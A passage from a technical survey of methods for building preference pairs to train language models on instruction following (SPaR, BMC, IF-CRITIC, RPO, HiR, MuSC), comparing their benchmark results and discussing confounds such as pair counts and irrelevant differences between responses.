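Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure the balance between wanted and unwanted differences. For each pair they took the gap in a reward model's scores, $r_\Delta$, as a proxy for the wanted difference. They used two distances for the total difference: the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, $e_\Delta$, and the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model, $p_\Delta$. Their measure is the ratio

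$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Across the models they trained, a dataset's average ratio correlated with the improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59. The correlations were weaker for the reward gap alone (0.43) and for the two distances alone (−0.51 and −0.55). They then selected new pairs from the same pools of sampled responses, choosing those with the highest ratio instead of the largest reward gap. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on its own responses, this cut the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356. The reward gap also shrank, from 0.042 to 0.036, but the trained model did better. These experiments concern general conversation, so they support the argument about irrelevant differences but don't test it on constraints.

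### Repairing a failed response

Cheng and colleagues build their pairs by repairing a failed response instead of sampling another one. In their method, SPaR, an actor answers instructions, and a refiner judges the answers and corrects the ones that fail. Both start from the same model. For the smaller models, GPT-4o-Mini generated the data used to prepare the actor (8,000 example answers) and the refiner (about 9,000 judgments and 3,000 corrections).

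Training then runs for three rounds of 10,000 prompts each. The actor writes several responses to each prompt, and the refiner judges each response several times and takes the majority verdict. A response that fails becomes the root of a search tree. The refiner writes several corrected versions of it and judges each one. If none passes, it corrects those versions in turn, until one passes or the search reaches its limit.

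Suppose a letter to the hotel guest has 160 words and no telephone number. One correction adds the number but leaves the letter too long, and another cuts it to 140 words but drops the refund, so both fail. The refiner then shortens the version with the telephone number, and this one passes. It becomes the chosen response, and the original letter becomes the rejected one. The failed corrections don't enter the actor's pairs, but the refiner trains on the verdicts they received and on the last successful step. If the refiner judges correctly, every pair is a dominated pair with a perfect chosen response. Each round gives about 5,000 pairs for DPO.

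The method uses tree search because single corrections often fail. On 200 test cases judged by GPT-4o, a single correction succeeded 69.5% of the time and tree search 79.0%. Sampling several corrections and keeping the best succeeded 74.0% of the time with the same computing budget as tree search. When the refiner judged its own corrections, the success rate of tree search was 90.5%. At least one in eight of the corrections it accepted would therefore have failed GPT-4o's check, and some of the chosen responses in training were probably flawed too.

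The edits also change more of the text than the story example suggests. The string similarity between the two responses was 0.90 for refined pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled ones. One reason may be that the refiner's prompt requires a version that meets all the constraints but doesn't require small changes. The smaller models could have learned to make small changes from their training examples, because GPT-4o-Mini had made its corrections with minimal revisions. The 70-billion-parameter model was used in both roles without that training.

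### Refined pairs against sampled pairs

Two synthetic tasks isolate the effect of irrelevant differences. In one, the model has to write a given letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected response is a lowercase string of the wrong length. The chosen response has the right length, and is lowercase in the refined pairs and uppercase in the "interfering" pairs. The model trained on interfering pairs quickly learned to write in capitals and counted less accurately than the model trained on refined pairs. The other task asks for a story with a given first and last sentence. The rejected story is missing a required sentence. The chosen response is the same story with that sentence added in the refined pairs, and a different story that includes it in the interfering pairs. Training on the interfering pairs made the model less accurate than it had been before training.

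The letter task shows what happens when an irrelevant feature always accompanies the label. The capitals were added deliberately, and features in real samples rarely match the label so consistently. The story task is closer to practice because independent sampling also changes the story.

Cheng and colleagues also removed the refinement data from the full method, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. IFEval's prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied, fell from 78.0% to 75.4% under strict checking. The model scored 73.4% before DPO, so the refinement data accounted for more than half of the gain. The FollowBench score fell from 68.8 to 65.7, slightly below the 66.8 it had before DPO. The IFEval difference is only about 14 of 541 prompts, which is weak evidence from one training run. Cheng and colleagues describe this condition only as omitting the refinement data, so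 the number of pairs may also have changed. Removing just the tree search lowered the IFEval score by 2.0 points and the FollowBench score by 1.7, and they suggest that having fewer pairs was part of the cause.

The main results are averages of IFEval's four accuracies and, for FollowBench, the average constraint accuracy over its five levels of difficulty:

| Model | IFEval: original | IFEval: before DPO | IFEval: after three rounds | FollowBench: original | FollowBench: before DPO | FollowBench: after three rounds |
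|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 78.0 | 81.8 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 74.2 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 83.4 | – | 86.1 | 70.8 | – | 74.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended slightly above GPT-4-Turbo's 81.3 on IFEval. It also beat two rival methods, Self-Rewarding (79.3) and Meta-Rewarding (79.9), in which the model judges its own independently sampled responses. These scores don't isolate the effect of the kind of pair, because the rivals started from a different checkpoint, trained both to answer and to judge. Cheng and colleagues note that mixing in the judging data seems to have lowered that checkpoint's performance.

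SELF, another rival method, complicates the case for preference pairs. It also refines responses, but it fine-tunes the model only on the correct ones, without preference pairs. With Mistral, it scored 74.0 on IFEval, compared with 75.5 for SPaR and 67.4 for Self-Rewarding. SELF therefore achieved most of SPaR's gain over Self-Rewarding on that benchmark without contrasting similar responses. With Llama, SELF scored 80.4 on IFEval but only 64.8 on FollowBench, four points below SPaR.

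### Minimal edits by a stronger model

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists BMC as a way to link the two responses in a pair. BMC starts from an existing preference dataset. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give GPT-4 both responses and ask it to improve the losing one with as few changes as possible, using the winning one as a guide. The edited response then replaces the winning one as the chosen response.

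In the A-to-F example, GPT-4 would edit Response 2. It could shorten the letter, make the tone formal and add the refund, as in Response 1, while keeping the telephone number and still avoiding exclamation marks. The new pair would then differ on A, B and C and no longer conflict over E and F. This outcome is not guaranteed, because the prompt doesn't mention constraints and no judge checks the result against any, so although BMC's pairs are close in wording, they are not constraint-level pairs.

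BMC also changes the loss. A token that differs between the two responses gets the weight

$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\ \delta\right)$$

while shared tokens keep a weight of 1. With $\delta = 2$, the setting for instruction following, each differing token counts two to three times as much as a shared one, and counts most when the model finds it unlikely. Jiang and colleagues tested the edited pairs and the weighted loss separately, which makes it possible to see what the pairs contributed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B after training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset:

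| Pairs and loss | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | Average length on AlpacaEval (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original pairs, DPO loss | 16.0 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 1,713 |
| edited pairs, DPO loss | 20.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 1,269 |
| original pairs, weighted loss | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.9 | 1,890 |
| edited pairs, weighted loss | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 1,285 |

With the ordinary DPO loss, the edited pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.6 points but slightly lowered the other two. The responses also became a quarter shorter, so the gain came in part because the model stopped learning that longer answers win, which fits the argument about irrelevant differences. Neither benchmark checks constraints one at a time, so these results can't show whether the model followed instructions more exactly.

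An ablation raises doubts about how much of the improvement came from similarity. GPT-4 wrote a damaged copy of the winning response to resemble the loser, and the original winner remained the chosen response. Under the weighted loss, training on these pairs gave a score of 18.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 17.7 for the original pairs and 22.4 for pairs with an improved loser. Jiang and colleagues argue that language models are bad at imitating realistic mistakes. It is also possible that much of the gain from improving the loser came from having GPT-4 write part of every chosen response.

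*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether revised pairs work better because the two responses are similar or because a stronger model wrote the chosen one. In its method, CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo revises a response by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In the control, GPT-4-turbo writes the chosen response from scratch. The average overlap in vocabulary was 43% for revised pairs and 24% for the control. The revised pairs gave the best results of the four datasets compared, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the closeness of the pairs was the main cause. GPT-4-turbo revised the responses to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, so this is evidence about general quality rather than about following specific constraints.

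Similar responses don't always make a useful pair. Jiang and colleagues sorted the original UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance and trained a model on each. The group with the most similar responses gave the lowest length-controlled win rate (7.7%), and the third group gave the highest (10.5%). Two independent responses that happen to be nearly alike may differ too little in quality for the label to be informative. Editing raised the win rate for the most similar group to 10.8%, because it made the responses in each pair more alike while deliberately improving one of them.

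### Replacing single verdicts in a critique

Wen and colleagues compared constraint-level and response-level pairs more directly while training IF-CRITIC, the judge whose scores served as a reward source for the DPO and GRPO runs described earlier. The pairs consist of critiques. A critique goes through an instruction's constraints in order and gives each constraint $k$ a segment containing an explanation $e_k$ and a verdict $j_k$ (1 for satisfied, 0 for broken). A critique can therefore be right about one constraint and wrong about the next, just as a response can satisfy one constraint and break another.

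The correct verdicts $j_k^*$ came from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote five critiques of each response. Two other models checked the critiques, Python scripts measured lengths, and a majority vote settled each verdict. Wen and colleagues inspected 353 of the verdicts by hand and found 96% correct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 60% of the critiques and kept the rest for preference training.

For each response in the remaining 40%, the fine-tuned model wrote ten critiques of its own. One with at least one wrong verdict became the rejected critique. The chosen critique $C_w$ is a copy of it in which only the wrong segments change:

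$$C_w = \bigcup_{k=1}^{n} \begin{cases} (e_k,\, j_k) & \text{if } j_k = j_k^* \\ (\hat e_k,\, j_k^*) & \text{if } j_k \neq j_k^* \end{cases}$$

The replacement explanation $\hat e_k$ comes from the model's own ten critiques. Among those that reached the correct verdict on constraint $k$, the procedure picks the explanation that is on average most similar to the others. Take a formal letter of 180 words that offers the guest a refund, and an instruction with three constraints:

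| Constraint | Correct verdict | Rejected critique | Chosen critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 150 words | 0 | "The letter is brief": 1 | "The letter has about 180 words": 0 |
| formal tone | 1 | "The wording is polite and formal": 1 | same text |
| offers a refund | 1 | "It offers to refund one night": 1 | same text |

The sentence mentioning 180 words comes from another of the ten critiques the model sampled from itself. If none of the ten had included the fact that the letter was too long, there would be nothing to insert, and the procedure would discard the pair.

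A response-level pair consists of two whole critiques, and the preferred one is the critique with more correct verdicts. Suppose a second critique gives a verdict of 0 on all three constraints. It is right only about the length, so the critique in the table is preferred, with two correct verdicts to one. DPO would then reinforce that critique's incorrect claim that a 180-word letter is brief. Even without such a conflict, the two critiques would differ in the phrasing of all three explanations.

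### Four ways of using the same critiques

Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the judge on four test sets. Three of the sets contain 150 instructions each, with human verdicts on every constraint. The fourth is the first turn of the Chinese part of Multi-IF, where the verdicts come from code. Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising satisfied constraints and one for recognising broken ones. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.

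| Training after the initial fine-tuning | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constraint-level pairs, self-sampled replacements | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.840 | 0.895 | 0.865 |
| constraint-level pairs, expert-written replacements | 0.828 | 0.836 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.826 |
| response-level pairs | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.805 |
| no preference training | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.841 | 0.819 |

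Response-level pairs did no better than no preference training. They tied on Multi-IF and scored 0.013 to 0.025 lower on the other test sets. These differences are small for test sets with between 250 and about 400 broken constraints each, so they are weak evidence of actual harm. Constraint-level pairs scored 0.054 to 0.066 higher than response-level pairs on every test set. The scorer can't explain this gap, since both kinds of pair relied on the same correct verdicts.

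The version without preference training is a stronger baseline than its name suggests because it was fine-tuned on all the expert critiques, not just the initial 60%. The table therefore compares using the remaining 40% as examples to imitate with using them to build preference pairs. Response-level DPO may have improved the judge it started from, but any gain was smaller than the gain from fine-tuning on those remaining critiques.

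The large gain required both changing only the wrong segments and replacing them with self-sampled text. When DeepSeek-R1's text replaced them instead, the mean gain over no preference training fell from 0.046 to 0.007 and disappeared on TRACE and Multi-IF. The corrected verdicts were identical in both versions, and only the author of the explanations differed. Self-sampled text was not enough by itself, since response-level pairs of this kind normally consist entirely of it and did not produce the large gain.

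Irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected critiques may explain this. If DeepSeek-R1 writes every replacement, its style appears only in chosen critiques, and DPO can reward the style along with the verdict, just as it can reward the capitals in the letter-writing task. Wen and colleagues give a related reason, that self-sampled text is closer to what the model would produce anyway. Their result is still somewhat surprising, because the model had already been trained on thousands of DeepSeek-R1's critiques, so the style should not have been new to it.

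A similar failure occurs in training agents, models that complete tasks over many steps. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses edited records of such tasks as the chosen responses and the unedited originals as the rejected ones. One type of edit pushed the model so far from its usual output that training diverged. DPO generally preserved accuracy better when it started from a model already trained on the edited records.

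Yet BMC and CLAIR improved models with chosen responses that GPT-4 had edited. A stronger editor can add better content, and that benefit may outweigh the disadvantage of unfamiliar text. The IF-CRITIC comparison offered no such benefit, because the model's own replacements already had the right verdicts. SPaR avoids unfamiliar text by having a refiner built from the same model as the actor write the corrections. IF-CRITIC and SPaR also both add a small loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen text. This may counter DPO's tendency, noted in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), to lower the probability of chosen responses when pairs differ very little.

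### From critiques to letters

A critique is easier to edit than most text because it has one segment per constraint, in a known order, and the judge is prompted to consider each constraint independently. An editor can replace the segment on length without changing the one on tone. The score is also easy to update because it counts verdicts, and correcting one verdict can't make another wrong.

A letter doesn't divide into segments that each satisfy one constraint. The sentence "We are sorry about the noise, Ms Ortega, and will refund one night" addresses the guest by name, offers a refund and helps set a formal tone, so an editor who rewrites it to fix the tone may drop the name. Adding a telephone number to a 148-word letter can push it over a 150-word limit. Some constraints, such as length, have no single passage to replace. To shorten a letter from 180 words to 150, an editor has to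 cut throughout, and the result may differ from the original nearly as much as a fresh draft would.

Constraints can become entangled, as they do in the instructions Wen and colleagues used to train assistants. One instruction asks for a conversation between two students at a restaurant, in three stages of at least two, three and three turns, with a total of no more than ten. The students should plan to see a kung fu film if the restaurant is Chinese and an animated film if it serves sushi. If a response has them eat sushi and choose a kung fu film, changing the film is a small edit, but changing the restaurant means rewriting their discussion of the food. If one stage is missing a turn and the response already has ten, adding the turn means removing one from another stage. For these assistants, Wen and colleagues used the response-level pairs described earlier and did not try to replace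 segments.

SPaR deals with side effects by rejudging the whole response after every correction. That makes it possible to edit prose, but it requires larger edits and more calls to the judge. Its results are also the better guide to what assistants might gain. Removing the refinement data lowered the Llama model's score by about three points on each benchmark, and at least part of that drop may come from a change in the number of pairs.

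The effect reported in IF-CRITIC could be larger or smaller than the effect for ordinary responses such as letters or stories. A critique's label depends on a few words of verdict surrounded by long explanations, so response-level pairs of critiques may contain more irrelevant text than pairs of short letters. But all critiques of a letter follow the same template and discuss the same constraints, which makes them more alike than two independent stories. The synthetic story task doesn't settle the question, because its constraints concern the first and last sentences, which an editor can add without changing anything else. A more informative experiment would repair letters that break tone or length constraints as well as letters that lack a telephone number, keep the judge and the number of pairs fixed, and compare the gain for each type of constraint.

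## Reversing the constraints a response failed

Repairing a letter is awkward because fixing one constraint violation can cause another. Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), the method behind the A-to-F example, avoids this problem by editing the instruction and leaving both responses unchanged. Huang and colleagues prompt a language model to reverse each constraint that the chosen response failed, so that the response satisfies every constraint in the new instruction.

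### Two instructions for the same two letters

In the hotel example, Response 1 leaves out the telephone number (E) and contains exclamation marks (F). RPO reverses those two constraints and keeps the other four, so Response 1 now satisfies all six instead of four. Response 2 originally satisfied D, E and F, but it fails the reversed versions of E and F, so it now satisfies only D.

Reversing A, B and C instead makes Response 2 perfect, so the same two letters also give a second pair with the opposite label:

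| Constraint | Instruction when Response 1 is chosen | Instruction when Response 2 is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A | under 150 words | 150 words or more |
| B | formal tone | a tone that is not formal |
| C | offers a refund | offers no refund |
| D | addresses the guest by name | addresses the guest by name |
| E | does not end with the telephone number | ends with the telephone number |
| F | contains an exclamation mark | no exclamation marks |

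In both pairs, the difference between the totals grows from one to five. The letters already differed on five constraints, and reversal makes all five differences favor the same letter. Reversal also makes the 3-to-3 tie that a counting rule discards usable, since either response can then win 6 to 0.

Reversing the failed constraints makes much better use of a small set of samples. Five responses to one query form ten combinations of two, and each combination can supply two preference pairs if its responses differ on at least one constraint. The five responses can therefore yield up to 20 pairs, all with a perfect chosen response, whereas direct sampling often produces no perfect response to these queries.

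### The loss and its margin

Let $\tilde x_w$ be the instruction after the reversal of every constraint that the chosen response $y_w$ failed. RPO compares both responses under $\tilde x_w$ and adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(\tilde x_w,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(\tilde x_w,y_l) - m_\gamma\big)$$

Here $m_\gamma$ is the margin, and $\gamma$ controls its size. The margin keeps the gradient larger for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 1, the sigmoid in the DPO gradient is 0.27, and a margin of 1 raises it to 0.5. At $\gamma = 0$ the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO on the reversed instruction. In an ablation by Huang and colleagues, RPO still beat DPO at that setting, so its advantage doesn't depend on the margin.

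Each pair still has one label and one multiplier, but the label is now right for every constraint. The update therefore no longer rewards a letter for breaking part of its instruction.

The letters themselves remain as different in opening, length and wording as any two samples. When both pairs enter the training data, however, many of these irrelevant differences cancel. Call the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the instructions under which each is perfect. At the start of training both pairs have the same multiplier, and their gradient brackets add up to

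$$\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_2)\big] + \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_1)\big]$$

Each letter becomes more likely under the instruction it satisfies and less likely under the one it breaks. If Response 1 opens with an apology, that opening gains probability in one pair and loses it in the other, so the model learns little general tendency to apologise. SPaR reduces irrelevant differences by making the two texts more alike, whereas this method keeps the texts fixed and changes the instruction. IOPO builds this kind of comparison into its loss. The opposing effects cancel only approximately, because the multipliers drift apart during training, and they don't cancel at all if the training set keeps just one of the two pairs.

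### Results on SysBench and Multi-IF

Huang and colleagues sampled five responses at each turn of a conversation and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the constraints. They trained models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters and tested them on SysBench and Multi-IF. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were:

| Benchmark | DPO | RPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench | 62.53 | 67.12 | 4.59 |
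| Multi-IF | 66.66 | 69.18 | 2.52 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RPO also scored above GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model.

RPO's gain over DPO varies widely between models. On SysBench, it was about 7 points for Llama-70B but only about 1 point for Qwen-72B. Since the two models are almost the same size, the difference must come from something else, perhaps how well each one already followed system messages or how varied its mistakes were. If a model's five responses all fail the same constraints, RPO has little contrast between them to train on.

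RPO's lead over KTO is also much smaller than its lead over DPO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. For their KTO baseline, Huang and colleagues deleted constraints from the instruction instead of reversing them. With Llama-8B on Multi-IF, RPO beat DPO by 2.52 points but beat this baseline by only 0.35. A lead this small can't establish that reversal works better than deletion, and it suggests that most of the benefit on Multi-IF is available without reversing constraints. The two methods also use different losses, so even a larger lead would not have isolated the effect of reversal.

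### Four times as many pairs

RPO can get more pairs than DPO from the same samples, which complicates its main result. The scores in Huang and colleagues' tables match DPO trained on 5,000 pairs and RPO trained on 20,000, but their sentence about the original sizes appears to swap the two methods. If the sizes that match the tables are correct, the extra pairs could account for part of RPO's 4.59-point lead on SysBench.

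Huang and colleagues control for the number of pairs, using sets of 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000, but the RPO and DPO sets still differ in other ways. Two RPO pairs may contain the same two responses with the chosen and rejected roles swapped, so 20,000 RPO pairs can contain far fewer distinct responses than 20,000 DPO pairs. The RPO pairs also contain more distinct instructions, because each reversal produces a new one. A model might benefit from that variety even if the labels were no more accurate.

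A developer who wants more DPO pairs from the same five samples has to accept combinations with a smaller difference in their counts, which are the most likely to conflict on some constraint. RPO can use the same combinations without this conflict. This is an advantage for anyone with a fixed sampling budget, so it belongs in the comparison, but it confounds a test of whether correct labels improve learning. The cleanest test of that would give both methods the same responses in the same combinations, so that only the instruction and the label differ.

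### Why a gap of one did worst

Another experiment grouped the training pairs by their constraint gap. Pairs with a gap of one produced the weakest model. On SysBench, pairs with a gap of two did as well as pairs with a gap of three or more.

This is compatible with the argument for repaired responses because repaired pairs have few irrelevant differences. When two independently sampled letters have a gap of one, the single relevant difference is mixed with hundreds of irrelevant ones.

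A second explanation is that the judge makes mistakes. If one in ten of the differences it finds were false, and its mistakes were independent, a pair with a gap of one would have a 10% chance of containing no genuine difference. That chance would fall to 1% for a gap of two and 0.1% for a gap of three. The second constraint would therefore provide nearly all of the protection, which fits the SysBench result well. Huang and colleagues present robustness to noise as a benefit of the larger gap that reversal creates.

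Neither explanation is certain. Pairs with large gaps also tend to come from instructions with more constraints, and training on such instructions may better prepare a model for benchmarks with many constraints. If the plateau at a gap of two is real, though, it limits the value of widening the gap. In the A-to-F example, deleting E and F would leave a score of 4 to 1, a gap of three, which is already past the point where larger gaps stopped helping on SysBench.

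### Does a constraint's opposite teach the constraint?

Every reversal assumes that learning to obey "end without the telephone number" teaches a model something useful about "end with the telephone number". This is plausible if the model learns to read the instruction about the telephone number and act on it, but less plausible if it learns the two requests as separate habits.

Some constraints are much harder to follow than their reversals. Few answers satisfy a request for exactly eight words, but almost any answer satisfies the reversed request, for any number of words except eight. A model could follow the reversed request without being able to count to eight. Similarly, reversing a request to answer in French permits every other language. Reversing such constraints makes the label correct but gives the model little practice at the hard part of the task.

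The wording of a reversed constraint may matter too. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short tasks with a required word count and varied only the wording of that requirement. Averaged over eleven models, compliance was 49.5% when the prompt asked for exactly N words, 39.0% when it told the model not to use more or fewer than N, and 28.9% when it told the model to avoid any number of words other than N.

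Negation alone doesn't explain the drop. A double negative, which told models not to fail to use exactly N words, scored 50.1%. In a separate comparison of nine models, an affirmative sentence with the number at the end scored only 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the standard form and 33.8% for the one with "avoid". These tests involved no training, but they show that phrasing affects how well models follow a requirement. Learning from a clumsy reversal may therefore transfer only partly to the plain constraint a user would write. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) likewise treats obeying negative constraints as a distinct capability and finds that researchers have studied it much less than obeying positive ones.

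*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) reports that APT, a robot-control model trained only on affirmative instructions, succeeded on 75.46% of affirmative instructions but only 8.20% of negated ones. NegaAlign, a method that builds training examples for negated instructions from the existing affirmative data, reached 88.45% on the negated ones. Moving objects on command is very different from writing letters, so the percentages don't apply directly to DPO, but the results suggest that a model needs examples of both affirmative and negated instructions, and that rewriting existing data can supply the missing kind.

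The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who rewrote single constraints in several ways. Some new constraints were incompatible with the original, so that no response could satisfy both, while others were stricter, looser, or partly overlapping. After DPO on all of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an instruction accuracy of 90.7% on 108 held-out IFEval prompts. Leaving out the incompatible constraints lowered this to 82.9%, the largest drop in the ablation, so they do seem to help with the original constraints. But leaving out any one of the other kinds lowered accuracy to between 84.3% and 85.9%, and the difference between 82.9% and 84.3% is less than two prompts. The ablation therefore supports varied rewriting more clearly than it supports incompatible constraints in particular.

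Li and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, from original constraints to incompatible ones. They conclude that existing methods improve on the original instructions but gain little on rewritten ones. Their numbers are less clear than that:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original constraints | Incompatible constraints |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 71.2 | 51.2 |
| rejection sampling | 75.7 | 62.5 |
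| From Complex to Simple | 74.1 | 53.7 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| all kinds of rewriting | 90.7 | 68.8 |

Rejection sampling, which pairs responses that pass a check with responses that fail it, gained more on the incompatible constraints than on the original ones. From Complex to Simple, in which a stronger model corrects the responses, gained about the same on both. Only AutoIF's gain didn't transfer. Li and colleagues' table comparing the kinds of constraint gives 84.1 for both From Complex to Simple and AutoIF, which makes their gains seem to transfer much less well. Their main table gives 74.1 for both methods, with the same constraint accuracies as the other table, so 84.1 is probably a misprint.

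RPO needs only a weak form of the premise. In the two pairs built from the hotel letters, each of the five disputed constraints appears once in its original form and once reversed, so the model also trains directly on the originals. This is not possible when every sampled response fails a constraint. If all five letters run past 150 words, RPO reverses the limit in every pair. Both letters then satisfy the reversed limit, so the label contains no information about length, and the original limit never appears in the training data. RPO can therefore teach a model least about the constraints it fails most often. A repair method such as SPaR can still produce a 140-word letter if its refiner can write one.

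### Constraints without a usable opposite

The chosen response is only guaranteed to become perfect if every response that failed the original constraint satisfies the reversed one. For the word limit, "150 words or more" meets this requirement. If the rewriting model sets a new threshold instead, such as at least 200 words, a 180-word letter fails both versions, and the supposedly perfect response violates its own instruction. This mistake is easy to make with soft constraints. A casual tone is the natural opposite of a formal one, but a curt or clumsy letter can fail to be formal without being casual. "A tone that is not formal" would cover every such failure, although few people would ask for it.

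Li and colleagues can tolerate imprecise reversals because they sample new responses for each rewritten instruction and check every constraint with code. RPO keeps the old responses, so an imprecise reversal goes directly into the training data unless someone judges the response again.

Compound constraints are also hard to reverse. Li and colleagues treat a requirement for exactly two paragraphs separated by a divider of three asterisks as a single constraint. A response with three paragraphs and correct dividers fails it, and so does one with two paragraphs and no divider. An exact reversal would have to permit both failures, so it would hardly be an instruction that anyone could follow on purpose. A rewriting model is more likely to reverse only half of the requirement, which may be the half that the response got right.

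Other constraints have a clear opposite that nobody should want a model to learn. If the hotel manager requires accurate prices and the letter gets one wrong, the reversed instruction asks for false prices. A rule against revealing other guests' details becomes a request to reveal them. Such pairs would teach the model to follow harmful instructions more exactly, so a developer would have to filter them out, either by dropping the pair or by leaving the broken constraint unreversed.

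Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some constraints cannot be reversed. They audited the reversal of 500 constraints and give examples that have no workable opposite. Some of the reversals their prompt produces also read oddly. They argue for the method because it makes the chosen response perfect without extensive sampling and filtering, and because the wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses gives training a clearer direction. The benchmark gains support this to some extent, since SysBench and Multi-IF contain no reversed instructions, and a model that had merely adapted to strange requests should not have improved on them.

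An instruction with exact reversals can't contradict itself, because the chosen response satisfies all of it. It can still be unlike anything a user would write. For example, a hotel manager would rarely ask for a formal letter with at least one exclamation mark, and a longer list of constraints makes such odd combinations more likely.

### Deleting the constraint instead

Removing the broken constraints is the simplest way to avoid unnatural opposites. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this in reinforcement learning with a method called Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). The model writes six responses to an instruction, and HiR selects two that failed. For each one, it deletes the constraints the response broke, gives the response full reward under the shortened instruction, and trains on it alongside the original six. The same response gets no reward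 under the full instruction, so the model learns to distinguish the two instructions, much as it does from the two hotel pairs.

The controls give some indication of how much deletion contributes. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning that rewarded only perfect responses reached an instruction accuracy of 76.2% on IFEval and 31.1% on IFBench. Adding randomly selected failed responses, paired with shortened instructions, raised these scores to 79.5% and 33.7%. HiR's selection rule, which favors varied responses early in training and nearly complete ones later, raised them to 81.0% and 35.8%. On FollowBench, however, random selection scored slightly higher than the rule (66.2% against 65.1%). The replayed responses also add examples to each training step, so some of the gain may come from extra data, as with RPO's 20,000 pairs, though the problem is smaller here.

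Deletion works for constraints that have no opposite, and the shortened instruction usually still reads like something a person would write. But deleting E and F leaves the hotel instruction with four constraints instead of six, and the model no longer learns anything from the pair about telephone numbers or exclamation marks. A model that fails often would train mostly on short lists, although it needs practice on long ones. Reversal keeps all six constraints, and on benchmarks with many constraints this may matter more than the wider gap.

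## Dropping constraints to produce the rejected response

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind RPO) deletes constraints before the model writes the rejected response, whereas HiR deletes them after a response has broken them. The model being trained splits up the instruction, drops constraints from it, and answers both versions. Building the pairs requires no stronger model or judge, because the label depends only on which version the model was answering.

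### A poem with two constraints missing

Huang and colleagues first have the model break an instruction into its constraints. They then remove about 30% of the constraints at random, but never the first, which usually states the task. The model turns the full and shortened lists back into ordinary instructions and answers each one. Its answer to the full instruction is the chosen response, and its answer to the shortened one is the rejected response. DPO training pairs both responses with the full instruction. The researchers discard instructions with fewer than three or more than ten constraints, and pairs whose two responses are identical.

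Their own illustration is a request for a four-line poem about a night scene, with five words in each line and no reference to the moon or stars. The shortened instruction leaves out the number of lines and the ban on the moon and stars:

| Constraint | Kept in the shortened instruction? | Chosen poem | Rejected poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| four lines | no | satisfies | fails (three lines) |
| five words in each line | yes | satisfies | satisfies |
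| night scene | yes | satisfies | satisfies |
| no moon or stars | no | fails ("Moonlight") | fails ("Stars") |

Training on this pair correctly teaches the model to prefer a poem with a fourth line. But the chosen poem opens with moonlight, which is banned, so the pair teaches nothing about the ban, and DPO raises the probability of a poem that breaks it.

The method would not catch this, because it assumes without checking that the chosen response satisfies every constraint and that the rejected one breaks the constraints dropped from its prompt. The only human check that Huang and colleagues report was a review of 200 samples for toxic content.

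A second illustration in the paper has a more serious flaw. The instruction asks for a sentence of exactly ten words about the night, with many words ending in "t" and none beginning with "n". The chosen sentence avoids "n" but has only nine words. The rejected sentence has exactly ten words, three of which begin with "n", so this pair has the A-to-F problem too. Both examples may be invented for the figures, so they don't show how often such pairs occur.

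### When the assumptions hold

Untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a constraint accuracy of 0.64 on CFBench. Suppose it satisfies a given constraint 64% of the time when the instruction includes it and 30% of the time by accident when it doesn't, and that the two responses are independent. Then the chosen response does better on the dropped constraint in 45% of pairs, the rejected response does better in 11%, and they tie in 44%. The tied pairs are uninformative about that constraint, but the preference label is correct for about four out of five of the rest.

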